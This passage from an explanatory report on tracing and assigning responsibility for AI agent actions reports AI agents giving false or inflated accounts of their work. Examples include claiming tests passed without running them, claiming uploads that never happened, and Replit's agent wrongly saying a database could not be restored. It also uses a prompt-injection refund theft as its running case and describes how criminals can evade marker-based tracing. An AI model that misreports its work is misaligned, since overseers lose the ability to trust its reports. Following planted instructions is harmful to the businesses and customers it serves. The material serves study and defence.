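According to Mahale, most monitoring software already records enough to reconstruct the sequence of steps. It does not record enough to rerun them with the same random choices. Recording the source of those choices adds almost no overhead if developers plan for it, but they cannot add it afterwards. Storing the probabilities adds the most overhead. Estimates are still possible without them, but are less precise.

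The software and hardware versions are on the list because language models can give different answers even with their randomness turned off. Mahale cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 answers to the same prompt came in 80 different versions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. They differed because the changing load on the servers altered how the computer grouped its calculations. Software that prevented this reduced the 80 versions to one. A shop that rents its model from a developer cannot install such software.

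Investigators can replay the refund run only with a harmless copy of the transfer service, and they have to show that the copy behaves like the original. All of this depends on the log being complete and unaltered.

### From a faulty component to a responsible person

If investigators had such a record and proved that the sub-agent's report caused the theft, they would have identified only a component. In these benchmarks, the "responsible agent" is the one that produced the decisive step, and Guo and colleagues identify it by looking up which agent wrote that step. The sub-agent cannot owe anyone 80 euros, and if investigators named the support agent instead, they would still have to look to the same shop and the same developer.

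People can also be missing from the list of candidates. A log of the agents' steps may contain the manager's click but not the earlier decisions by people at the shop and the developer that made the theft possible. A method that has to select a step from the log will select one even if the main fault lies outside the log.

*Verifying the Verifiers* examines whether a failure came from the agent or from a defect in the task. On a set of programming tasks, human annotators agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.93 out of 1. The best AI judge, which could run the code itself, reached 0.83. Weaker models too often attributed failures to the task and made up plausible excuses for the agent. The distinction would have mattered in OpenAI's hacking test, where many tasks were impossible, because a defective task suggests that whoever designed or approved it is responsible.

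Even then, someone has to ask what that person knew, what they could have done and what their job required. An engineer looking for the cheapest repair might have the transfer service compare the name on each account with the customer's name. That could be the best way to prevent another theft, but the transfer service would be to blame for this one only if it already had a duty to compare the names.

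## Linking an agent to the person behind it, 2024 to 2026

In the refund run, the customer knew which shop to write to, but the thief would be harder to find. Suppose the thief also uses an AI agent, which sends fake refund emails to hundreds of shops. Each shop can see the emails and a bank account number, but not which company's model wrote the emails or who started the agent.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes an "attribution gap". The victim has a record of what the agent did, and the vendor (the company that hosts the model) has a record of whose account the agent used, but nothing connects the two records. The paper's example is the break-in at Hugging Face. The company could reconstruct the agents' actions but found nothing in the traffic that pointed to OpenAI. Chocron and colleagues admit that human attackers are just as hard to trace, and that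 investigators can solve individual cases with platform records, payment trails and court orders. They worry that this slow work won't keep up with the number of incidents that agents can cause.

### Borrowed logins

Honest users create the same gap without meaning to. Many people give an agent their password, or let it run under their account on their computer. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency, warns that a website may then be unable to tell the agent from its user. Other people give the agent an API key, a fixed string of characters that opens a service to any program presenting it, so the key doesn't identify who is using it.

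Part of the trouble is that existing login systems assume a human user. OAuth 2.0 is the standard that lets, for example, a calendar app read flight times from an airline without learning the traveller's password. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and one app is contacting one service. An agent may act hours later and call several services in a row. Developers who use OAuth unchanged therefore tend to let the agent reuse its user's token (the digital pass a service accepts) or give it a key with broad access. If the shop's agent had logged in as the support manager, the transfer service's records would show the manager making 60 payments in ten seconds.

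### An identifier for each instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session, its own identifier, much as each aircraft has a tail number. Many people use the same model, so knowing only which model sent an email would hardly help identify who was behind it. An attacker may also have hijacked one session while the rest behave normally. The identifier would come with information such as the deployer's name, past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created this one or that it created.

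Links between agents are useful when one agent starts others. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent sets up sub-agents at several companies to make scam phone calls. The telephone provider stores each sub-agent's identifier with the call record. When victims complain, the police take the identifiers to the deployers, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably find the user by tracing internet addresses, so the identifiers might only save time.

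A user can break these links by copying text from one session into another by hand. Identifiers can also be forged. Whoever receives one has to know that nobody altered it on the way, that the claimed issuer issued it, and that the instance presenting it did not steal it from another. Encryption and digital signatures can deal with most of this, but the recipient must still trust the issuer, a question that Chan and colleagues leave aside.

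The identifier normally doesn't include the user's name. It points to a session that the deployer can look up, but it doesn't show whether the user permitted what the agent did in that session.

### One token, from the manager to the sub-agent

Delegation tokens are meant to provide that evidence of permission. In the simplest version, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends, the agent stops posing as its user and presents a token that identifies both of them. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, add a signed statement of what the user has allowed. They build on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, an extension through which a provider such as Google confirms who a user is. At the shop, their scheme might work like this:

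1. The manager logs in with an identity provider, which issues a token for the manager.
2. The manager registers the support agent with the same provider, and the agent receives a token of its own.
3. The manager signs a delegation token. It contains digital fingerprints of the other two tokens, so nobody can substitute a different agent. It allows the agent to read refund emails and pay up to 100 euros per customer, until noon.
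4. The support agent starts a sub-agent and passes on a narrower permission, to read the emails about one order and pay nothing.
5. The transfer service receives a payment order with the delegation token, and checks the signatures, the expiry time and the limit before it pays.

The hand-off to the sub-agent is the least developed step. South and colleagues suggest that an agent could describe its limits to another agent in ordinary language. The second agent would reply with the exact permissions it understands itself to have, and the first agent or the user would approve them. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to the same standard, is stricter. It bars agents from passing on more permission than they have and requires systems to check the whole chain of delegation.

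These tokens would not necessarily have prevented the theft. A payment of 80 euros is within the limit, so it would have passed the transfer service's checks. Ordinary software that allowed refunds only to the account the customer paid from would have stopped it. South and colleagues insist on fixed limits of this kind because a language model can misread an instruction in ordinary language or follow a planted one.

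With the tokens, the shop could prove that its support agent ordered the payment under the manager's authority, but not why the agent did so. *Auditable Agents* (2026) also distinguishes who had permission to act from who caused the result, and describes the second question as largely unsolved when several agents are involved.

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes recording every action under the delegation that authorised it, whether or not the person intended the action. The theft would then appear under the manager's name, which would show whose authority the agent acted under, but not who was at fault. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. A shop could use that distinction to register a director as the agent's owner,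 although in the paper's design the owner also issues the delegation.

### Tracing an agent by what it reads

A thief is not going to sign a token. The protocol from Chocron and colleagues needs no cooperation from the agent's user, only from the vendor. An authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a marker where the agent will read it, and the vendor searches its logs for that marker. For the fake refund emails, the steps could be:

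1. A shop reports the emails. The police answer from the shop's address and ask the sender to quote return number RMA-7T4Q19, which they have just made up.
2. The thief's agent reads the answer and passes it to the hosted model as input.
3. The police give the number to each participating vendor, along with the few minutes in which the agent must have read it.
4. The vendors search their logs for those minutes. The one that finds the number looks up the account.

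If the police cannot write to the agent, they can leave marked files or pages where they expect it to go next. If they guess wrong, the agent never reads the marker.

Codes like this work well against users who aren't trying to hide. Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they had put into a conversation or into a web server's replies to a hacking agent. But a criminal can run software that rewrites all incoming text before the model receives it. The protocol relies on traits that survive rewording to identify such users, such as a writer's mood or the layout of a web page. Each trait is common, so the authority secretly picks a few from a long list, and the vendor reports any session that shows enough of them. The list used for conversations has 30 traits, which allows 142,506 combinations of five.

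They tested this in three settings. For chat agents, they generated 200,000 conversations and rewrote some of the user's messages to show the chosen traits. For agents that collect text from websites, they marked 10,000 real pages and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked ones. For hacking agents, they used fifteen puzzles in which an agent has to break into a website and find a hidden string. The table gives the results with five traits. In the last test of evasion, the attacker knew the full list of traits and rewrote any that appeared.

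| Agent | Traits needed | Found, no evasion | Found, text reworded | Found, listed traits rewritten | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web collection | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Some of these detection rates may be too high. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more text to analyze, and Chocron and colleagues did not test it on marked and unmarked samples of equal length. The three detection rates for hacking agents are also consistent with a sample of just 28 marked sessions.

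False alarms are a bigger problem in practice. If a vendor had 10,000 innocent chats running in the chosen minutes, a false alarm rate of 1.5% would flag 150 of them along with the thief's. Requiring six traits out of nine lowers the rate to 0.2%, or 20 innocent chats, but the vendor then finds only 79% of the marked chats. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a ranked list for people to review. The police could also mark the same agent a second time and keep only the accounts that match both times.

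The paper argues that evading detection harms the agent's work, because the traits carry information the agent needs. In a separate chat test with nine traits, rewriting them more than doubled the length of messages and lost over a quarter of the names and numbers, and the vendor still found 84.7% of the marked chats. But the paper does not measure this damage in the test where detection fell to 19.2%, so it is unclear whether it would have hindered a scammer. An attacker can also drop every conversation that shows too many of the listed traits. In one test this removed 84% of ordinary conversations, which would ruin most scams.

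Even a correct match identifies only an account, which fifty employees may share or the thief may have stolen. If the police left the marker on a public page, a stranger's agent could have read it too, so the vendor would have to check the rest of the session for the fake emails. In the Hugging Face case, a search could have led to OpenAI within hours if OpenAI's logs covered its internal tests, but it could not have identified a particular employee.

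### Privacy, stolen keys and models run at home

All three methods make it easier to watch people as well as agents. South and colleagues note that an identity provider could see which services a person's agents visit. Using a different pseudonym for each service, or credentials that reveal only the facts a service needs, would reduce this tracking but make the system more complicated. Chan and colleagues add that times and activities can identify a user even without a name, and that companies could track a long-running agent much as they track people with cookies. Attackers could also use identifiers to single out particular agents and their users, according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025).

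Chan and colleagues would therefore ask for identifiers mainly where an agent makes large payments or contacts people, and attach the user's identity only when the stakes are high. Services would still admit agents without identifiers, perhaps with a limit on how much they can do. This is a sensible compromise, but the thief, like anyone else who values anonymity, could use an agent without an identifier.

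The marker protocol does not require anyone to carry an identifier, and the police never see unrelated sessions. But the vendor must store what each user's agent reads, linked to that user's account, and scan all the sessions in the chosen minutes. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept requests only from authorised parties and to keep a record of each one. These safeguards protect people only if whoever authorises the requests is trustworthy, since a government could use the same search to unmask a critic.

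Stolen credentials can make an innocent person look guilty. NIST recommends tokens that expire quickly, grant little access and are tied to a secret key, so that a copied token is useless without the key. These measures don't help when a planted instruction tricks an agent into misusing its own valid token. Asking the user to approve more actions may not help either. NIST expects people who get constant requests to click "allow" without thinking, and their approval then proves very little. Chan and colleagues conclude that an identifier should never be the only evidence against someone.

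Agents are hardest to trace when a person runs an open model on their own hardware, because no vendor has a log and no deployer issues an identifier. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case, arguing that the most capable agents mostly depend on hosted models and that even criminals use hosted models. They have a point, and an agent program on a home computer is still traceable if it calls a hosted model, but the argument will weaken as open models improve. Chan and colleagues suggest an automatic service that issues identifiers to people who run their own agents, similar to the one that gives websites free security certificates. Honest hobbyists might use it. A bank or telephone company could turn away agents that lack an identifier, but that would not reveal who was running them.

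### Where the standards stand

NIST is still planning its project on agent identity. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked companies and researchers in February how to tie an agent's actions back to a human's authorisation. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference notice, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The planned project covers agents inside organisations, such as the shop's support agent, and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources, such as the thief's, for possible later work.

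NIST points to OAuth and to SPIFFE, a standard that gives programs cryptographic identities, as tools companies can use now. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, is meant to carry permissions along a chain of people and agents and narrow them at each step. The FIDO industry group is looking at ways to bind agents to consumers' identities, work that NIST describes as being in "early phases". On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued NIST's series of posts on the subject. The NCCoE project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still includes a request for comments and lists a draft project description as a later step.

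There is more agreement on who should do what. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that model developers report major changes to a model, agent developers build the systems that issue credentials, and deployers keep those credentials up to date. If this division became accepted practice, it would help show who had neglected their duty when an agent could not be traced. It is not yet routine even in government. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports the official Doug Cossa as saying that the US has no unified system across its agencies for establishing an agent's identity.

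There appears to be no independent survey of how many organisations can trace an agent's action to a person. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) states that most organisations cannot say who is responsible when their AI systems cause harm, and offers its own governance framework as the remedy. It cites a figure of more than 80 machine identities for every human one in companies, which comes from other sources and counts all kinds of automated accounts and access tokens, not just AI agents. A company with that many accounts could still trace every action if it had recorded who was in charge of each account.

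## Records and documentation that can settle responsibility, 2026

To pass part of the loss on to the developer or the transfer service, the shop would have to show what happened during the run, which a delegation token does not record. *Auditable Agents* sets out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. It writes that verdict as *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), and each condition supplies one element:

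- Action recoverability (*s*): the record contains the actions that matter, in enough detail to reconstruct them. An entry that reads "payment sent" without an account number is not enough.
- Lifecycle coverage (*c*): the record covers the whole run, including retries, approvals and hand-offs. An email that a person approved looks different if a policy check had already blocked an earlier version.
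- Policy checkability (*ν*): an auditor can decide from the record alone whether the action broke a stated rule.
- Responsibility attribution (*r*): the record links the action, through any tools and agents, to the person who started the run.
- Evidence integrity (*σ*): nobody could have changed the record unnoticed.

The paper also defines measures for these conditions. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and record fidelity is the average share of necessary details that the record keeps for each one. If the shop's log listed all 60 payments but kept only two of the five details needed to reconstruct each one, its coverage would be 100% and its fidelity 40%. A system counts as auditable if every measure reaches a threshold suited to the system's use. The paper gives no guidance on setting the thresholds, so a company could pass by choosing low ones.

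The paper's central claim is that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". It defines accountability as an auditor's ability to determine whether the system followed its rules and to assign responsibility if it did not. Bovens's definition is less strict, so a shop that has lost its logs can still be accountable, because a court can question it and make it pay.

### One missing field

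Suppose a shop requires staff or software to phone the customer before paying a refund into a changed account. To check compliance, an auditor needs to know whether the account had changed, when any call took place and when the payment went out. If one of these fields is missing from every relevant entry, nobody can tell from the record whether the shop complied.

Logging more payments in the same way does not help. One missing field can also make many rules impossible to check. If the log does not record where each account number came from, an auditor cannot check the rule about phone calls, a rule that refunds go only to the account the customer paid from, or a ban on taking bank details from emails.

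The paper calls this "not a deep result". The result also depends on which fields count as required. If a rule allows only refunds that are under 100 euros and go to a confirmed account, a refund of 150 euros breaks it, even if the record doesn't show whether the account was confirmed. Gaps in a record therefore make it harder to prove that a company followed its rules than to prove that it broke them.

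All this applies only to rules that software can check. Whether an email reveals a customer's identity is often a matter of judgement, and the paper leaves rules that depend on such judgements for later research.

### The refund run in two logs

A thin log of the customer's refund might contain four entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 09:02 | Run started |
| 09:47 | Read email: success |
| 11:40 | Approval: yes |
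| 11:40 | Payment of 80 euros: success |

A full log of the same events would look more like this:

| Time | Who or what acted | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Manager | The whole instruction, with the agent's permissions and tools |
| 09:02 | Support agent | Model version and stored notes, including the one about refunds under 100 euros, its date and the remark behind it |
| 09:47 | Sub-agent 12, started by the support agent | Full text of the email, including the white text, and the report that the account change is verified |
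| 11:31 | Support agent | Usual payment service down, search of the tool directory, choice of the transfer service and its terms |
| 11:40 | Manager | The list exactly as the screen displayed it, and one click six seconds later |
| 11:40 | Support agent | Order to pay 80 euros into the new account, with the transfer service's reply |

The two logs let an investigator answer different questions:

| Question | From the thin log | From the full log |
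|---|---|---|
| Did the refund go out? | Yes | Yes |
| Into which account? | Unknown | The one in the thief's email |
| Why did the account count as verified? | Unknown | Probably the planted sentence, which a rerun could test |
| Did anyone phone the customer first? | Unknown | No call appears |
| What did the manager see? | Unknown | 60 lines, all marked "verified" |
| Who decided to give the agent the tool directory? | Unknown | Unknown, unless the permission record names someone |
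| Who should bear the loss? | Unknown | Unknown |

The full log would therefore protect the manager from the blame that an approval record alone invites.

A missing record of a call doesn't prove that nobody called, because someone may have phoned without the software recording it. *Auditable Agents* treats this as an open problem and suggests that systems mark the start and end of every phase. For example, the shop's software could record "call: none" before each payment instead of leaving the space empty.

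### How a hash chain works

The shop keeps this log and may be at fault, so it has a reason to alter the entries. *Auditable Agents* rates how well a record is protected on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry undetected. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, a hash chain links them, and at level 3, they also carry digital signatures.

A hash function turns any text into a short string, often called its fingerprint. Changing a single digit of the text gives a different fingerprint, and finding another text with the same one is practically impossible. With *H* as the hash function, the fingerprint of entry *n* is

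*h*ₙ = *H*(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁),

so each fingerprint depends on all the entries before it. At the shop, the protection would build up as follows:

1. The software computes the fingerprint of the first entry and stores it in the second.
2. It computes the fingerprint of the second entry, including the stored one, and continues like this to the end of the log.
3. Someone later changes the account number in entry 40. Its fingerprint no longer matches the one in entry 41, and a checking program reports the break, as *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes.
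4. A forger who controls the whole log can get around this by recomputing every fingerprint from entry 40 onwards.
5. To prevent that, the software signs the entries with a secret key. Anyone can check the signatures with a matching public key, but a forger without the secret key cannot produce new ones.
6. The shop itself may hold the secret key. So it also sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party every hour, and if it rewrites the log afterwards, the new chain will not match what the outsider holds.

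The outsider can be a timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator runs the protected log itself, others still have to trust the operator. If a company signs an old log after a complaint, the signature protects the log only from later changes, and the company may have altered it before signing.

### Who writes the record

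A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. *Hearsay* (2026) studies the records kept by harnesses, the software that runs AI agents. In all sixteen frameworks it examined, only the harness wrote the record. AI models and a human panel read records of test runs, some of which the researchers had altered. Readers could identify the fault in up to nine runs out of ten, but the best of them noticed only half of the alterations.

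*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a follow-up to *Auditable Agents*, cites another result from the same work. A hash chain that a harness kept over its own log exposed none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28. This is expected because the chain protects whatever the harness writes, true or false. But a buyer told that an agent's logs are "tamper-proof" may well assume they are also complete.

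Zhao gives the example of a firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make this checkable, the firm has to state in advance the exact rule, the period, the records that would settle the matter, who writes each of them, and how to decide. Here the agent writes one log, a server that issues permissions writes another, and the mail gateway writes a third. Zhao works through several invented situations:

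- The firm can produce only the agent's settings, which include an approval step. They don't show what the agent sent, so the claim is undecidable.
- All three logs agree on an email's recipient and attachment, and a person approved it beforehand. That email complied.
- The agent's log contains a click in its own chat window, but the server's complete log contains no permission. The email broke the rule, and the firm's claim is false.
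- The firm has lost the server's log for the relevant hour. Nobody can decide whether the email complied, and losing the log is a separate failing.
- The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the gateway delivered four. The fourth is undecidable, because a person may have used the same account.

An agent's log alone cannot confirm a firm's claim that a person approved everything the agent did. The agent could send three approved emails one month, then the next month send three approved emails and a fourth without approval, leaving the fourth out of the log. The two logs would be identical, so no one could tell from them which month included the unapproved email. One proven exception is enough to refute the firm's claim, but confirming the claim requires an independent record that would have caught any exception.

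The shop therefore cannot prove from its agent's log alone that someone always phones customers about changed accounts. The telephone company's call records might help. Zhao's proof assumes that such outside records are accurate. The shop could dispute that if the records came from the transfer service, because the service might have to share the loss.

Zhao also wants each permission to name the exact recipient and file, though one permission may cover a batch. In the refund run, the manager could have approved a list of 60 exact accounts and amounts that included the thief's account. The payment to the thief would then have been fully authorised and very well documented.

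Figuera (2026) proposes in *Notarized Agents* that the service receiving an agent's request write the independent record. The service signs a receipt for what it received, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The transfer service's receipt would fix the amount, the account and the time, and neither the agent nor the shop could alter it. But the decisive step, the sub-agent's misreading of the email, would have no receipt because no outside service was involved. The scheme also needs each service to cooperate, including one that the agent found in a directory that morning.

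### What checking costs

Checking and recording every action need not slow agents down much. *Auditable Agents* reports tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it takes effect, scans it for signs of danger and compares it with the company's rules. Aegis then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls in a row, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model usually takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay.

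Writing the record probably accounts for very little of that delay. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a different checking system, reports 0.73 microseconds for each hash-chained record, less than a thousandth of a millisecond. These figures leave out storage costs and the time people spend reviewing the calls on hold. That review time would have mattered much more to the shop's manager, who had 60 refunds to approve by noon.

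Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records met four of the five conditions but only partly met the one on responsibility. They identified the program that made a call and the session it belonged to, but not the full chain of delegation that led to the call. In the refund run, such records could document the support agent's payment order in full without linking it to the sub-agent's false report.

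The paper cites a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects to show how far current systems are from meeting the conditions. The scan produced 617 security findings, of which the scanner rated 269 critical. In 64% of all findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the language model. The paper argues that if these projects lack basic security, they are unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

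That inference is reasonable but indirect, because the scan did not test the projects' logs. The number may also be too high. A later version of the same tool produced 680 findings for OpenClaw and then classed 615 as probable false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its extensions by design. The six projects may have fewer false alarms, but only 134 of their 617 findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier. One OpenClaw finding resembles the shop's problem with stored notes, because an add-on contained instructions for the agent to change its memory file, which affects later sessions.

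The same team wrote the paper and developed the scanner, Aegis and the method for recovering missing logs, and it calls for independent replication. The team has not yet audited any working system against all five conditions.

### When only the text survives

People often copy an agent's output into an email or a report without the log. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) developed a way to identify afterwards which agent wrote each passage. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes how likely it is to choose particular words. Readers do not notice the change, but an auditor who holds all the keys can test how well each one fits the passage.

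For every token *j* and every agent *a*, the auditor computes a score *x*ⱼ(*a*) that tends to be higher if *a* wrote the token. Single scores are unreliable, so the auditor averages them over a window of *w* tokens:

*f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) × [*x*ₜ(*a*) + … + *x*ₜ₊ᵥᵥ₋₁(*a*)].

The agent with the highest average probably wrote that stretch of text, and a lasting change in the pattern marks the point where another agent took over. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. The best competing methods, which also hide signals in the text, reached about 74% to 84%.

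Identifying which agent wrote a passage is easier than identifying which one caused a failure. Nian and colleagues removed all agent names from the transcripts in Who&When. With their method, a language model then identified the agent at fault in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 33% to 54% when the names were present. Without the method, it succeeded in at most 4.2% of cases, but that comparison favors the method because a transcript without names gives the model almost nothing to answer with.

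If the shop had lost its log but kept the list of refunds, this method could show which sub-agent wrote "verified". It could not recover the thief's email or the payment order. It works only with agents that carry the signal from the start, so it cannot help with a thief's agent. It also cannot help with text that someone has thoroughly rewritten.

### What agents report about their own work

An agent's summary of its run cannot replace a log. Replit's agent wrongly told its user that he could not restore his database, and recent tests suggest that misleading reports are common. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that had to review sets of files. In 67.9% of the runs, they left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on these runs were misleading. In some, the agent claimed a full review,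 and in others it did not mention the unread files.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares coding agents' reports with their session logs. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the text of the test files without running them. Another reported uploading its changes to a shared server, although the log contained no upload.

Other reports overstate the results of work the agent did do. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested part of a plugin with a stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would now start normally. The plugin froze at the next attempt to start it. The paper recommends that agents report only what their actions establish, in this case that one isolated test succeeded.

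The same advice would have helped at the shop, where the sub-agent could have reported that an email contained a new account number and a sentence calling it verified. The manager would then have had a reason to question that line. An investigator who later reads "verified" should treat it as something the sub-agent wrote and look in the log for a record of the check.

### Customers' data in the log

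The full refund log contains customers' emails, bank details and complaints. The shop would hold all of this data on 60 people because one payment went wrong, and anyone who broke into the log could use it too.

The shop can partly solve this by storing each email separately in encrypted form and putting only its fingerprint in the log, which keeps the sensitive text out of the chain. *aiAuthZ* uses a similar design, in which an organisation can erase the encrypted contents after a set time without breaking the chain. The fingerprint still shows whether a surviving copy of an email is genuine. But if no copy survives, nobody can find the white text that was in the email, so the shop has to choose a retention period that outlasts most disputes.

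Zhao would limit the independent second record to the fields needed to decide whether the agent followed the rule. This protects privacy well when the organisation knows in advance what it will have to prove, but works less well when something unexpected happens. A shop that recorded only account numbers and approvals would have met its own payment rules but discarded the email that explained the theft. *Auditable Agents* suggests redaction, encryption and selective recording, but says it has not established which of them preserve enough detail for an audit.

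### Documents from before the run

The shop would need a permission record to show who decided, months earlier, that the agent could choose its own payment tools. The record would include that person's name, the date, the limits on the access and the reason for granting it. The shop would also need a named owner for the agent with the authority to change those limits, much like the overseers Thompson proposed.

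Such documentation is less developed for agents than for ordinary online services. Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, point out that a conventional service has a formal description of what it accepts and returns, while agents advertise their abilities in informal, non-binding language. They also find no established practice for numbering versions of an agent or managing it after its model changes. If the developer updated the model the night before the theft, the shop might not know which version it had approved.

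*Auditable Agents* proposes a short form, the Auditability Card, to accompany every agent system. It adapts the idea of model cards, but describes the records a system keeps instead of its accuracy. The paper fills one in for Aegis:

| Question on the card | Answer for Aegis |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls with full arguments, output, time and decision |
| Which phases of a run does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, waiting and approved calls, but not delegation chains |
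| Which rules can software check? | Rules the company configures, with each decision stored beside the call |
| How much of the responsibility chain is available? | The immediate executor and session, and part of the chain above |
| What protects the record? | Signatures and a hash chain |
| What happens if logs are missing? | No recovery of its own |

A buyer would learn from the card, before signing a contract, that Aegis cannot trace a payment back through several agents. But the card doesn't include the name of a responsible person, so a company could complete it without having appointed one. Zhao also asks who writes each record. Official templates don't yet cover this information. According to Zhao, NIST's draft guidance on AI documentation covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no section for describing an approval step.

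Developers publish little about their agents' safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Only four of the agents had their own safety evaluations. Developers may have more in their files, and a court could order them to produce it. But the shop had to choose its agent without those files, and a developer that published nothing can hardly blame the shop for overlooking a known weakness.

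### Who keeps which log

Logging also needs someone whose job it is. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but Zhao notes that it does not specify which records would settle a given claim. Experts who met at a conference that Singapore organised in May 2026 went further and divided the work among the companies involved:

- Agent developers build the logging system. It should capture inputs, tool calls with their details, results and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected, and let users inspect what the agent did for them.
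- Deployers adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs against tampering, and set up monitoring and alerts.
- Whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents, keeps the records consistent across agents and organisations.

Under this division, the company that built the support agent would be at fault if the software could not store the sub-agent's input. The shop would be at fault if it had switched that feature off or left the log open to changes. The experts gave no separate logging duty to the developer of the underlying model, although the developer may be the only party that knows exactly which version answered on Monday morning.

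It is clear who must keep records consistent when one company coordinates all the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes this case from two others. In one, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, which could include a common log format. In the other, agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. If the thief used an agent to write the fake email, that agent met the shop's agent on the open internet. Nobody was coordinating the two agents, so nobody had a duty to keep a joint record.

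## Who must answer in law: rules, lawsuits and bills up to December 2026

A court can decide who pays for a loss even if nobody kept a joint record of how it happened. This is because every legal claim puts the burden of proof on someone, usually the claimant, and that person loses if the evidence is missing. The outcome of a dispute over an AI agent therefore depends heavily on which facts must be proved, and the main legal doctrines require proof of quite different facts.

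### Agency law

An agent in law is someone who acts with another's authority, such as a company's buyer. The Workday case uses the word in this sense. The principal, who gives the authority, must honour contracts that the agent makes within it.

Under American common law, only a person can be an agent, so software that spends a shop's money is not legally the shop's agent, even if it does much the same job as a human buyer. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of that law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. This can be stricter for the user than agency law would be, because the shop could argue that a human buyer had exceeded their authority, but would find it harder to argue this about its own instrument. Most American states also have statutes under which software can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. In one of those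 states, the shop in the refund run would probably have to honour the terms its AI agent accepted from the transfer service.

The comparison with employees works less well for accidents. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong, usually carelessness, but software cannot be careless in the legal sense because it owes nobody a duty. The claimant has to show that a person or company was careless, or persuade the court to treat the software's conduct as the company's own, as the Hamm court did with Aesthetify's chatbot. Courts may be less willing to do that when a stranger has planted an instruction that makes the agent act against the interests of the company running it.

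S. 5051, a bill from US senator Mark Warner, would let people appoint "custodial user agents" to shop, post or change account settings for them, and would require online platforms to admit these agents on fair terms, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A draft summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) lists duties similar to a trustee's. The agent would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, keep real-time records for the user, and get the user's specific consent before passing on its authority. The summary assigns these duties to the agent, although only a person or company could pay for a breach. Davis Wright Tremaine also point out that the bill leaves open when an agent can legally bind its user.

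### Negligence and defective products

A court can decide a negligence claim without deciding what an AI agent is, because the claim concerns the conduct of people and companies. It could find that the shop was careless to put 60 payments behind one button and let its agent pick the payment service. The thief's crime would not necessarily excuse the shop. A stranger's deliberate crime often breaks the legal link between carelessness and loss, but not when reasonable care would have included guarding against that crime, and by 2026 planted instructions were a well-known danger.

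Even a careless company may owe nothing if the loss is purely financial. American and English courts generally do not let people sue strangers in negligence for money lost without injury or property damage. Moffatt's case fell under an exception for misleading statements to someone who relies on them. The refund customer doesn't need to sue in negligence because the contract of sale binds the shop. But the shop would probably fail to recover the 80 euros from the model's developer unless a contract between them allowed it.

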